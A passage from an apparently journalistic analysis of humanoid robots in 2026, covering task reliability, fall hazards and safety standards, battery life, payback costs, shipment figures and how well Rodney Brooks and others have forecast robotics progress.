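|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Figure's Helix 02 model, from January 2026, gives an idea of what the leading companies' robots can do. It controlled a humanoid during a four-minute kitchen task with 61 separate actions and no human help. A robot needs to succeed at about 98.9% of its actions to have a 50% chance of finishing such a run without a mistake.

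The formula assumes that one mistake ruins everything, which is too harsh. People drop things all the time and pick them up again. Suppose the robot notices a failed step and gets back into position with probability *r*, then tries once more. Its success per step becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) · *r* · *p*

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it can recover from half its mistakes, that chance rises to about 60%. If it can recover from 90% of them, the chance is about 90%, the same as if it had made only a tenth as many mistakes. Teaching a robot to recover from mistakes may well be easier than teaching it not to make them, so critics who quote only the 37% are overstating the problem.

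Recovery has limits, however. A robot that misjudged a wet plate once will probably misjudge it again, so a second try often helps less than the formula implies, and some mistakes, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone. Robots that learn by imitation are also trained mostly on successful demonstrations, so a slip can put them in a situation they have never seen, where they are more likely to slip again. To address this, Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 on failed attempts and human corrections, labeling the data for quality and mistakes so that the model could learn from bad runs without imitating them.

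The robot also has to notice that something is wrong and decide quickly what to do. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks robots are very limited at this, and has written that sending people to the Moon is more straightforward than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher. Robots have since handled dishes on video, but the videos don't show that they can do it reliably. Some companies have people help the robots. One laundry-folding partner of Physical Intelligence has remote specialists who step in when a robot gets stuck, and it counts falling interventions as a sign of progress.

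Memory is another constraint. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's robots could keep track of about 15 minutes of their own actions by summarizing them as text. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, isn't worried. He thinks robotics companies should perfect tasks of five to ten minutes and leave the planning to general-purpose AI models. This would work well for a job that divides easily into short tasks, such as clearing 20 identical tables, but less well for rebuilding an engine, where what a mechanic finds in one step often changes the plan for the next.

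### How to read a demonstration video

Most people see these robots only on video, and a video can be entirely genuine and still give the wrong impression. Some questions to ask:

- Is a person controlling the robot? Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024, and people were almost certainly teleoperating them.
- Is the video sped up? Holson dropped his rule against this for the second list because he had given up on getting companies to follow it. Physical Intelligence labels its clips, some of which run at double speed.
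- How many takes were there? A robot that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 takes. Only a success rate over a stated number of attempts settles this.
- Has the robot practiced with this object, in this room? Physical Intelligence's staff peeled so many oranges for training that they joked the corner grocery must have noticed.
- What counts as success? "Progress" gives credit for unfinished work. In the air fryer test, the robot could earn three of the four points and leave the door open.
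- Did anyone help, by coaching the robot, resetting the scene or taking over for a moment?

An uncut video of a stranger's kitchen, with objects that the stranger chose, would answer several of these at once.

### What optimists can fairly claim

Robots have improved faster than skeptics expected. Holson designed his tasks to be too hard for the methods of the time, but robots completed nearly all of them about 15 months sooner than he expected. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

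Progress since then has been just as quick. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence needed a separately tuned model for each Olympic task. By April 2026, a single model could make the sandwich, turn the shirt and drive through the door about as well as the separately tuned ones. Google DeepMind's gains of 30% to 100% came just over three months after *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the previous version. At this pace, a claim that robots can't do a particular short chore may already be out of date.

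Robots may still not become both versatile and reliable soon. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the last 4% at Mercedes to be difficult, and Parada points out that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks. A general-purpose humanoid needs both. Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids. AgiBot tops the Olympic medal table* (2026) reports that the 2027 Robot Games will shift toward housework, including ironing clothes and preparing complex dishes, which should be a better test of this than a sprint.

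## What must a humanoid robot achieve to do paid work safely?

A humanoid robot that can iron a shirt could still be too dangerous to work near people. Safety is the first requirement because it determines where the robot can work. Buyers also need the robot to last, run for most of the day and cost less than the labor it saves.

### Why a stop button can make things worse

Industrial and warehouse robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so pressing the same button could make it fall on the person who pressed it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says falls after a loss of power are a new hazard that older robot rules did not have to cover, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

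Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, had a milder version of this problem. People worked close to its robots Baxter and Sawyer, and a falling arm could have hurt someone underneath. Its engineers designed a circuit that needed no power and used the current from the unpowered motor as a brake. Brooks thinks a similar solution may be possible for walking robots, but says someone still has to invent it. Brakes on the joints would not be enough, because a robot that freezes in mid-step can still fall over.

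The motors can also make a fall more violent. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip they pump a lot of energy into their legs to recover. If the robot recovers, its legs push the excess energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it falls, they swing freely and can hit anyone nearby hard. People, by contrast, store energy in their tendons as they walk and reuse it at the next step. Brooks advises staying at least three meters from a full-size walking robot. A Digit once fell when he was much closer than that, and he has not gone near a walking one since.

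### Twice the height, sixteen times the energy

Brooks argues that making a full-size humanoid safe takes more than a little extra work beyond a half-size one, because of how mass scales. If every length of a robot doubles, its volume and mass rise eightfold (2³), and he concludes that the energy involved does too. People who have stood beside a half-size humanoid often felt safe, so they may underestimate the work that remains.

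For a fall, that is too low. The energy that a falling robot releases is

*E = m · g · h*

where *m* is its mass, *g* is gravity and *h* is how far its center of mass drops. Doubling every length multiplies *m* by eight and *h* by two, so the energy rises sixteenfold.

A robot 1.8 meters tall that weighs 70 kilograms, Musk's figure for Optimus, would release about 620 joules when it topples, if treated as a uniform column. That is as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight releases when dropped from over six meters. A half-size copy would weigh just under 9 kilograms and release 39 joules, as much as the 10-kilogram weight dropped from 40 centimeters. The taller robot's head would also hit the ground about 40% faster.

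Brooks's reasoning about the motors needs the same correction. He assumes that the larger robot accelerates its limbs at the same rate, which takes eight times the force. But the limbs also move twice as far, so the energy again rises sixteenfold. This correction strengthens his argument. A real full-size robot is not an exact enlargement, and its designers can save weight with better materials. But a leg's strength grows only with its cross section, so Brooks expects larger robots to need proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

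### Cages, lighter bodies, wheels and kneeling

The established way to make robots safe is to keep people away from them. Earlier models of Digit had to work behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A commenter who was evidently from Agility told Brooks that such work cells are generally accepted in robotics, so humanoids need no special treatment in the short term. That is a fair reply, but Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 each. If he means feet, the cells would take up 30,000 square feet. Employers who have to build them also lose much of the benefit of a robot that was supposed to fit into existing workplaces.

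Making a humanoid robot lighter makes it less dangerous, and Brooks thinks many manufacturers build light robots for this reason. But a lighter robot is also weaker, so it can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed.

A wheeled robot avoids most of the problem if its base is wide enough to keep it upright without power. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer, but says even they have great difficulty getting safety approval.

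Agility wants to keep the legs and control how the robot goes down. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* explains that Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance. If the person comes very close, it can fold its legs and sit. This is good engineering, since halving the height of the center of mass halves the energy of any fall that follows, although Tangermann (2026) made fun of it in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a manager stop a robot instantly, and systems that give the robot information beyond what its own sensors detect.

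Kneeling works only if the robot notices the person in time and still has power and working joints. It does little to help if a gear breaks mid-step. Homes are harder still because they have children, pets and half-hidden objects. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit says that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems needed to learn from every failure. iMerit sells data services, so it benefits if robot makers agree.

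Brooks has predicted that without new types of mechanical systems, walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people through 2035. Digit 5 should be a good test of that prediction, because Agility is relying mainly on sensing and software. Some customers should get it in the first half of 2027, and Agility plans general availability by the end of that year. In reply to Brooks's September 2025 essay, the commenter from Agility called a 24-month schedule for leaving the work cell "conservative", so the company is still roughly on time.

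### The safety standard is not finished

Digit 5 will probably go on sale before there is a standard for robots like it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for factory robots, driverless trucks and service robots, but none of them fits robots like Digit 5, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard. The truck standard excludes balancing machines, the factory-robot standard doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and the service-robot standard doesn't cover industrial sites.

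The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels they have. ISO avoided the word "humanoid" partly because the industry can't agree on what one is. ISO approved the project in May 2025. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved, and Franklin was aiming for publication around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard. The text is now a committee draft, and ISO's 89 voting member countries still have to approve it.

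Even when finished, the standard won't establish whether a humanoid is safe at home. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator. A second part will cover how companies install the robots on their sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision now in final approval, applies to homes and public places and addresses physical contact between robots and people.

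ISO standards are voluntary, so a company can legally sell a robot without waiting for one. Franklin points out that standards become hard to avoid once customers or regulators ask for certification. Until then, each buyer has to judge the manufacturer's own safety evidence, and research offers limited help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety. Fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity, although a hacker who took control of a 70-kilogram robot could defeat many of its physical safety measures.

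### How long it lasts and how long it runs

One of Rethink's Sawyer robots had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down in an Oregon factory in late 2025. All of Agility's Digit robots combined had logged a little more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. The comparison favors Sawyer, which stood in one place and had no legs to wear out. Still, it suggests how many hours of work factories can get from the machines they already buy, and how little anyone knows yet about how long a walking robot will last.

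Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a battery that charges in nine minutes. In theory, it could work for almost 22 hours a day, and Agility promises more than 20. That would mean about 14 charges a day, or more than 5,000 a year. Many lithium-ion batteries wear out after 1,000 to 3,000 full cycles, and fast charging tends to shorten their lives, so a robot on this schedule could need several batteries a year unless Agility has chosen an unusually durable type.

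The robot has new legs for repeated lifting. It can carry 50 pounds (23 kilograms), up from 35, and reach shelves 7.2 feet high, up from 5.5. These changes let customers spread its cost over more jobs.

### A payback sum

The average price of a humanoid robot fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). But the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that the robot accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deployment, so a $30,000 robot would cost about $150,000 in total to deploy.

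Other costs continue after installation. A press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, lists high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles to adoption. The release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), gives no amounts, so some inputs below are guesses.

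| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the robot | $30,000 | IDC average, from Koetsier |
| Total cost of deployment | $150,000 | McKinsey's ratio |
| Working time | 20 hours a day, 250 days a year | Agility's claim for Digit 5, from TecnoAndroid; the days are an assumption |
| Speed relative to a person | 40% | Leju's robots at ZhaoFeng, which take 35–40 seconds to a worker's 15 |
| Cost of human labor | $25 an hour | Assumption, for an American warehouse including benefits |
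| Supervision | $2.50 an hour | Assumption, one person for ten robots |
| Upkeep | $7,500 a year | Assumption, a quarter of the robot's price |

The payback time in years is

*C* / (*H* · (*s* · *w* − *v*) − *m*)

where *C* is the cost of deployment, *H* the hours worked per year, *s* the relative speed, *w* the hourly cost of a worker, *v* the hourly cost of supervision and *m* the yearly upkeep. With these inputs the robot replaces $50,000 of labor a year and costs $20,000 to run, so it pays for itself in five years. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

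| Change | Net saving per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 5 years |
| The robot works twice as fast | $80,000 | 1.9 years |
| The robot costs half as much | $33,750 | 4 years |
| The site runs one eight-hour shift | $7,500 | 20 years |
| One person supervises two robots instead of ten | −$20,000 | Never |

Halving the robot's price shortens the payback period by only a year, because most of the money is spent on other things. The robot's speed and how much supervision it needs matter far more, and both depend on its skill. Kelleher's hope of a return within a couple of years is plausible for GXO if its robots become about twice as fast as Leju's and need little help.

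This calculation overstates the cost per robot at large sites, where many robots would share much of the cost of software and integration. It also leaves out the cost of dropped goods and stopped conveyors, and it assumes that the robot lasts five years. At this pace, that means 25,000 hours of work, which is well within what a Sawyer managed but more than a third of the hours the whole Digit fleet has logged.

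Customers can avoid some of this risk by renting, which leaves the manufacturer to worry about how long the machine lasts. The IFR reports that selling robots as a service is already the dominant model for transport and logistics robots in the United States.

### What is in paid work in late 2026

Digit has the clearest record in the West. It works at nine customer sites, including those of the parts supplier Schaeffler, GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. But its maker, Agility, took in only about $1.8 million in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140 million. Agility has more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but Financial Express' *Agility Robotics to go public in $2.5 billion deal* notes that these depend on the company meeting certain milestones.

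Car plants offer less evidence of routine work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, or about one part every 50 seconds. The company then retired that model and said the forearm was the part that failed most. The pilot was long and useful, with more published detail than most. Boston Dynamics' Atlas is still in training at Hyundai's Georgia plant, where Hyundai plans to start using it to sequence parts in 2028.

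These numbers are typical of the car industry. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, says carmakers are piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026).

UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026, up from an earlier target of 2,000 to 3,000, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). It shipped only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. In the third quarter it had 19.8% of a market of just over 16,000 robots, or roughly 3,200. A new lifelike series for receptions and exhibitions contributed to that growth, so the total is a poor guide to how many UBTech robots work in factories.

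Galbot, a Beijing company, may have the best example of a humanoid in ordinary commercial use. Its pharmacy robot rolls on a wheeled base, takes boxes off shelves and puts them in a chute for delivery workers. When a reporter for Understanding AI watched one in May 2026, it needed about 40 seconds per item. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast, which would be up to 180 items an hour. The robot needed training for every new product, so it is far from general-purpose. But Galbot's pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from pilots to daily store operations, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

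AgiBot is growing fastest in jobs that mainly involve attracting and guiding visitors. It expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Its wheeled G series also loads machines and assembles parts for manufacturers such as Longcheer and Joyson. But Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says manufacturing and warehouse use across the industry is still at the proof-of-concept stage. He expects more visible growth there in the first half of 2027.

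### How many robots, and who buys them

Estimates of the 2025 market differ by a factor of three. The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for professional use. Fortune (2026) cites Omdia's figure of more than 13,000 shipments, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) gives 16,000. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, puts production above 20,000. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. For example, the IFR leaves out consumer models and robots under 140 centimeters. Unitree objects to AgiBot counting robots on wheels (*Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026), and has an obvious reason to, because it would lead the market if only two-legged robots counted.

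All the estimates show rapid growth in 2026. They range from 19,100 to nearly 25,000 robots for the first half of the year. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months is more than 38,000.

Most buyers, however, don't want the robots for manual work. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 is 34% for entertainment, 27% for data collection and research, 19% for guiding and serving visitors, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. That leaves about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses worldwide, compared with the roughly 542,000 ordinary industrial robots that companies installed in 2024.

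IDC puts the share for research and education, performances, and government data centers at 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025. TechNode (2026) seems to contradict both firms by putting the share for "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70% of shipments. The most likely explanation is that "commercial" includes robots that people rent for shows or put in shop entrances.

A humanoid robot in a factory may not do enough work to justify its cost. Wang found that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world applications. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* reports that most of these projects were small trials, often with government subsidies. The industry has found buyers for tens of thousands of robots, but much of the demand is for research, robot training or display.

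### Brooks's list, eleven months later

In January 2026, Brooks listed twelve things a person has to accept to believe humanoid companies' promises. Most are shortcomings of the robots, and the last two concern what chief executives say about them. Some have become less convincing since, and a few were already doubtful when he wrote the list.

| Brooks's point | Does it still hold? | Evidence by December 2026 |
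|---|---|---|
| Robots have shown no practical work | No | Digit was already moving totes for GXO; Galbot's robots now serve pharmacies daily |
| Grasping is painfully slow | Mostly | Leju's robots take more than twice as long as a worker; Galbot has doubled its speed |
| No human-like use of several fingers, unseen objects or the whole body | Mostly | Laboratory hands can do parts of this, but not reliably across tasks |
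| Robots work alone on video, but people teleoperate every live demonstration | No | Digit and Galbot's robots work autonomously at customers' sites |
| Plans for homes rely on remote operators | Partly | 1X offers them; Figure has tested its own model in 30 homes |
| Robots are unsafe to be near while walking | Yes | Digit 5 is meant to change this in 2027 |
| Robots can't get up after a fall | No | Unitree's boxing robots were getting up unaided in 2025 |
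| Batteries last minutes, not hours | Mostly | Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes |
| Robots can't recharge themselves | No | UBTech showed a Walker S2 changing its own battery in July 2025 |
| Robots can't physically support elderly people | Yes | Light robots lack the strength, and heavy ones are dangerous if they fall |
| Executives promise robots that do most things within a few years, but they do none | Partly | They do a few narrow jobs |
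| Executives promise adoption far faster than for any earlier technology | Yes | One promised robots in 10% of US homes by 2030, or about 13 million; IDC expects shipments of just over 750,000 worldwide that year |

Physically supporting elderly people may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Faster hands and better batteries would help with most of the others, but a robot that can hold up a 70-kilogram person must be strong and probably heavy. If it loses its balance, it could fall on someone too frail to move out of the way.

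## How reliable are forecasts about robots?

On January 1, 2018, long before the current boom in humanoids, Brooks published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Executives rarely do this. But a skeptic can also score well by being vague, or by predicting only that unlikely things won't happen, so Brooks's record needs the same scrutiny as Musk's.

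### How Brooks keeps score

Most of his predictions have a "no earlier than" date. "No earlier than 2028" means that something will not happen before 2028, but it could happen that year, in 2060 or never. A "by" date means that it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. His tables contain 36 "no earlier than" dates and ten "by" dates.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Outcome |
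|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something similar by 2024, with remote human help |
| Two companies launch people into orbit on US rockets | By 2022 | Missed; the second did so in 2024 |
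| Space tourists make short flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Missed |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | None yet |
| Robots carry packages from a vehicle to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | None yet |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |

"No earlier than" dates are easy to get right, because most ambitious technologies arrive late or not at all. Someone who in 2018 predicted "no earlier than 2028" for every robot idea would score very well today without knowing anything about robots. Brooks has had more trouble with "by" dates. He missed two in spaceflight, and three of the others required only that academics or journalists start writing about the limits of deep learning.

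Brooks's doubts were still informative, because prominent people were promising the opposite. He reproduces twenty forecasts that executives made about self-driving cars around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those came true. He thinks his own predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

He admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing. As late as January 2023, he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. He also failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 launches in its first eight years to a total of 582 after 16 years. This doesn't lower his score, because he had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so a forecaster can score well and still miss a major development.

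### When a result arrives in another form

In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived earlier than he predicted but differ from what people had promised. His main example is Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver but sometimes get guidance from remote staff. Another is the flying car, a term that used to mean a car that could also fly and now usually means an electric helicopter.

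The category protects Brooks from being wrong, at least partly. In 2018 he predicted that a taxi service like Waymo's would not exist before 2032, but a passenger who got into an empty car in San Francisco in 2024 would reasonably have said that one already did. Brooks is also less strict when a technology arrives in an unexpected form that helps his forecast. He counted language models as the next big thing "beyond deep learning", although he himself writes that they are built on deep neural networks.

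In other cases he has been stricter with himself. In his July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers toward his prediction about service in 50 cities, which made the prediction more likely to be judged wrong. He also leaves the original wording in place, so readers can score the prediction differently.

Remote help matters because somebody has to pay for it. A household humanoid that needs a person's help for one minute a day is a very different product from one that needs it all afternoon. Brooks says that how often people intervene will determine whether self-driving cars make money. If he set a maximum intervention rate in advance, he wouldn't need the extra category.

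### What would refute his forecast for 2036

Brooks's forecast about pathetic hands and unsafe walking robots comes from *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which he posted in spring 2025. The forecast only covers the years through 2035. Brooks has since added that the hands in use may improve markedly and still be pathetic compared with human ones.

"Pathetic" is hard to refute without a number. His other writing suggests a fair test, because he complains that companies never show a robot grasping things it can't see or handling several small objects in one hand. He would be wrong if robots did both at roughly human speed in routine paid work at many sites before 2036, but one good hand in a laboratory would not be enough to refute him.

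The safety forecast has a bigger loophole because it applies only "without new types of mechanical systems", so Brooks could attribute almost any success to a new mechanism. A walking robot with today's kind of motors and joints would refute the forecast most clearly if it worked among people for years and rarely hurt anyone, and Digit 5 could become that robot.

Brooks also still gives 2040 as his hopeful date for dexterous robot hands. If both forecasts are right, hands will go from pathetic to generally available in about four years, which would be very fast progress by his standards.

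### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research.** A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes far longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, but neural networks took over image labeling only in 2012. Once an idea works, improvements can come every six months.
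- **Hype.** This can take less than a year. In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later almost every AI advertisement on the buses was about them.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically needs 20 years or more, and hardware needs longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987.
- **Economic change.** Electricity, air travel and shipping containers each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

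On this view, people who see robots improve every six months and expect them to spread as quickly are confusing research with deployment.

The distinction is useful, but the durations are unreliable. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and about half of American adults had a smartphone within six years of the first iPhone. ChatGPT spread quickly partly because it ran on computers and phones that people already owned, and smartphones did partly because they replaced older phones on existing networks.

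Factories can also increase production very quickly when buyers are desperate. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) found that American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War. During the war in Ukraine, drone makers that started in small workshops reached more than two million drones a year. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

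These cases suggest that deployment can be fast when the product already works, its parts are easy to get, and buyers don't have to change much to use it. Humanoids don't yet meet the first condition. They partly meet the second, thanks to the electric car industry, and their human shape is supposed to meet the third.

When a reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and said the comment proved him right. That is a poor answer, because if disagreement counts as evidence for his theory, nothing can count against it. Someone could also look up whether the cycles are getting shorter.

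### Why a human shape invites overestimation

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), Brooks writes that people are "lured in" by human language in chatbots and by human appearance in robots. In an earlier essay, he gave designers the rule that people take a robot's appearance as a promise of what it can do. People expect very little of a disk-shaped vacuum cleaner, but they seem to expect a machine with a head, arms and five-fingered hands to do everything a person can.

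When we see a person do one thing, we can usually guess what else they can do. Someone who can dance can almost certainly also open a door or carry a cup, but a robot may have learned only the dance. Brooks describes the mistake of assuming the robot can do more as confusing performance with competence. He lists it under generative AI, but it explains the appeal of a backflipping humanoid equally well.

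*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies about AI. One is a form of Moravec's paradox. Another is to assume that success at a narrow task is a first step toward general ability, when the later steps may need a completely different method. A third is to describe machines in words normally used for people, such as "learn" and "understand", and then take those words literally. The name "Optimus Academy" is an example, because it suggests pupils who will graduate able to work.

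These are reasons to distrust a first impression, but they don't show how good robots will be in 2030. Someone who overestimates a humanoid today can still underestimate how fast it will improve.

### What experts expected

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. Many put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

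Larger surveys have since asked about specific tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. A task counted as feasible once a top laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year if it tried. The combined forecast gave even odds that folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee would be feasible within ten years. It gave the same odds for wiring a new house within 17 years and for solving a famous open mathematical problem without human help within 27.

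The researchers expected robot electricians about a decade before an AI that could solve a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, appeared with the help of AI, about 24 years ahead of the forecast, while no robot can wire a house. Occupations in computing and mathematics were the most common answers to a question about which would be among the last to be automated.

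Experts were too optimistic about laundry. In the first survey of this series, in 2016, their midpoint forecast for folding laundry was about six years away, or around 2022. In 2026 robots can fold shirts, but much more slowly than a store employee. The experts' excessive pessimism about mental tasks such as mathematics is therefore no reason to move every robot forecast earlier.

Wording also affects the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year when machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task, and the other half gave the probability that this would happen by fixed years. The first group's midpoint was 17 years away and the second's was 34. When Grace and colleagues asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks", the date moved from 2047 to 2116. They suggest that, among other possible reasons, "occupations" may have made people think of physical work. *Explaining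 a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a similar complaint about the newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because even its "slow progress" scenario for 2030 includes capable household robots.

That panel has often been too cautious about software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but its definition excludes physical work, so the date is weak evidence about humanoids.

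Some surveys are hardly forecasts. The Robot Report describes one in which 77% of technologists agreed that humanoids would bring fun to the workplace and, over time, become commonplace co-workers, but the statement gave no date. FutureFive Australia reports that Forrester found 69% of people in charge of automation were adopting humanoids or planning to. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of about 4,000 humanoids going to factories and warehouses worldwide in half a year, unless "planning" includes people who have only begun to consider it.

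### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasts of sales are easier to check. Bank of America expected makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, so shipments would have to more than triple in the fourth quarter to reach 90,000. The bank may define a humanoid more broadly than Counterpoint does, but if it doesn't, its forecast will probably prove wrong within a year.

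Extrapolating trends is even less reliable. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, reaching about 16,000 robots. If that continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't expect this to happen, because growth from a tiny base is easy and most buyers so far want robots for research or marketing.

They also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Production could then reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, or 5 to 10 million if nearly everything went well. The executive who promised humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030 would need about 13 million. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million over those three years, factories worldwide would make about 7.5 million robots in total. So that promise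 would probably fail even if robots became that capable by the end of 2027.

Even basic inputs to such forecasts are uncertain. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces about 12 million strain wave gears (also called harmonic reducers) a year. The Chinese calculation that a million Optimus robots would need six times world output implies annual production of only about 2.3 million.

In mid-2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would cost $20,000 or less by 2030. Prices are already close to that, so the outcome depends mostly on what counts as "general-purpose" and "learning". The users also list the unclear criteria as a factor.

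Skeptics' forecasts can also be wrong. The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion, at 15 times its valuation nineteen months earlier. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, the report's review of its mistake, explains that investors were willing to pay for the possibility of success years before there was evidence of it. Even if skeptics are right about the robots, they may be wrong to predict a collapse in funding.

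### Does the hype cycle predict anything?

Humanoids had only just started to climb on Gartner's 2024 chart, so if they follow its curve, a peak and then a collapse should come next. But the chart gives no dates for either. Its vertical axis, "expectations", has no unit, so nobody can measure whether humanoids passed the peak in 2025 or will pass it in 2029.

Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer tested Gartner's hype cycle against the company's own charts in 2010. They found problems in both its theory and its record, since many technologies did not follow the predicted curve. Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert returned to Gartner's data in 2016 and again found inconsistencies. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with this model.

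The predicted recovery after a peak is the least reliable part of the forecast. Brooks lists technologies that peaked spectacularly and then achieved little, such as the metaverse and Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed. All the companies formed to sell Hyperloop have shut down. A chart based only on technologies that survived would omit such cases and make recovery look normal.

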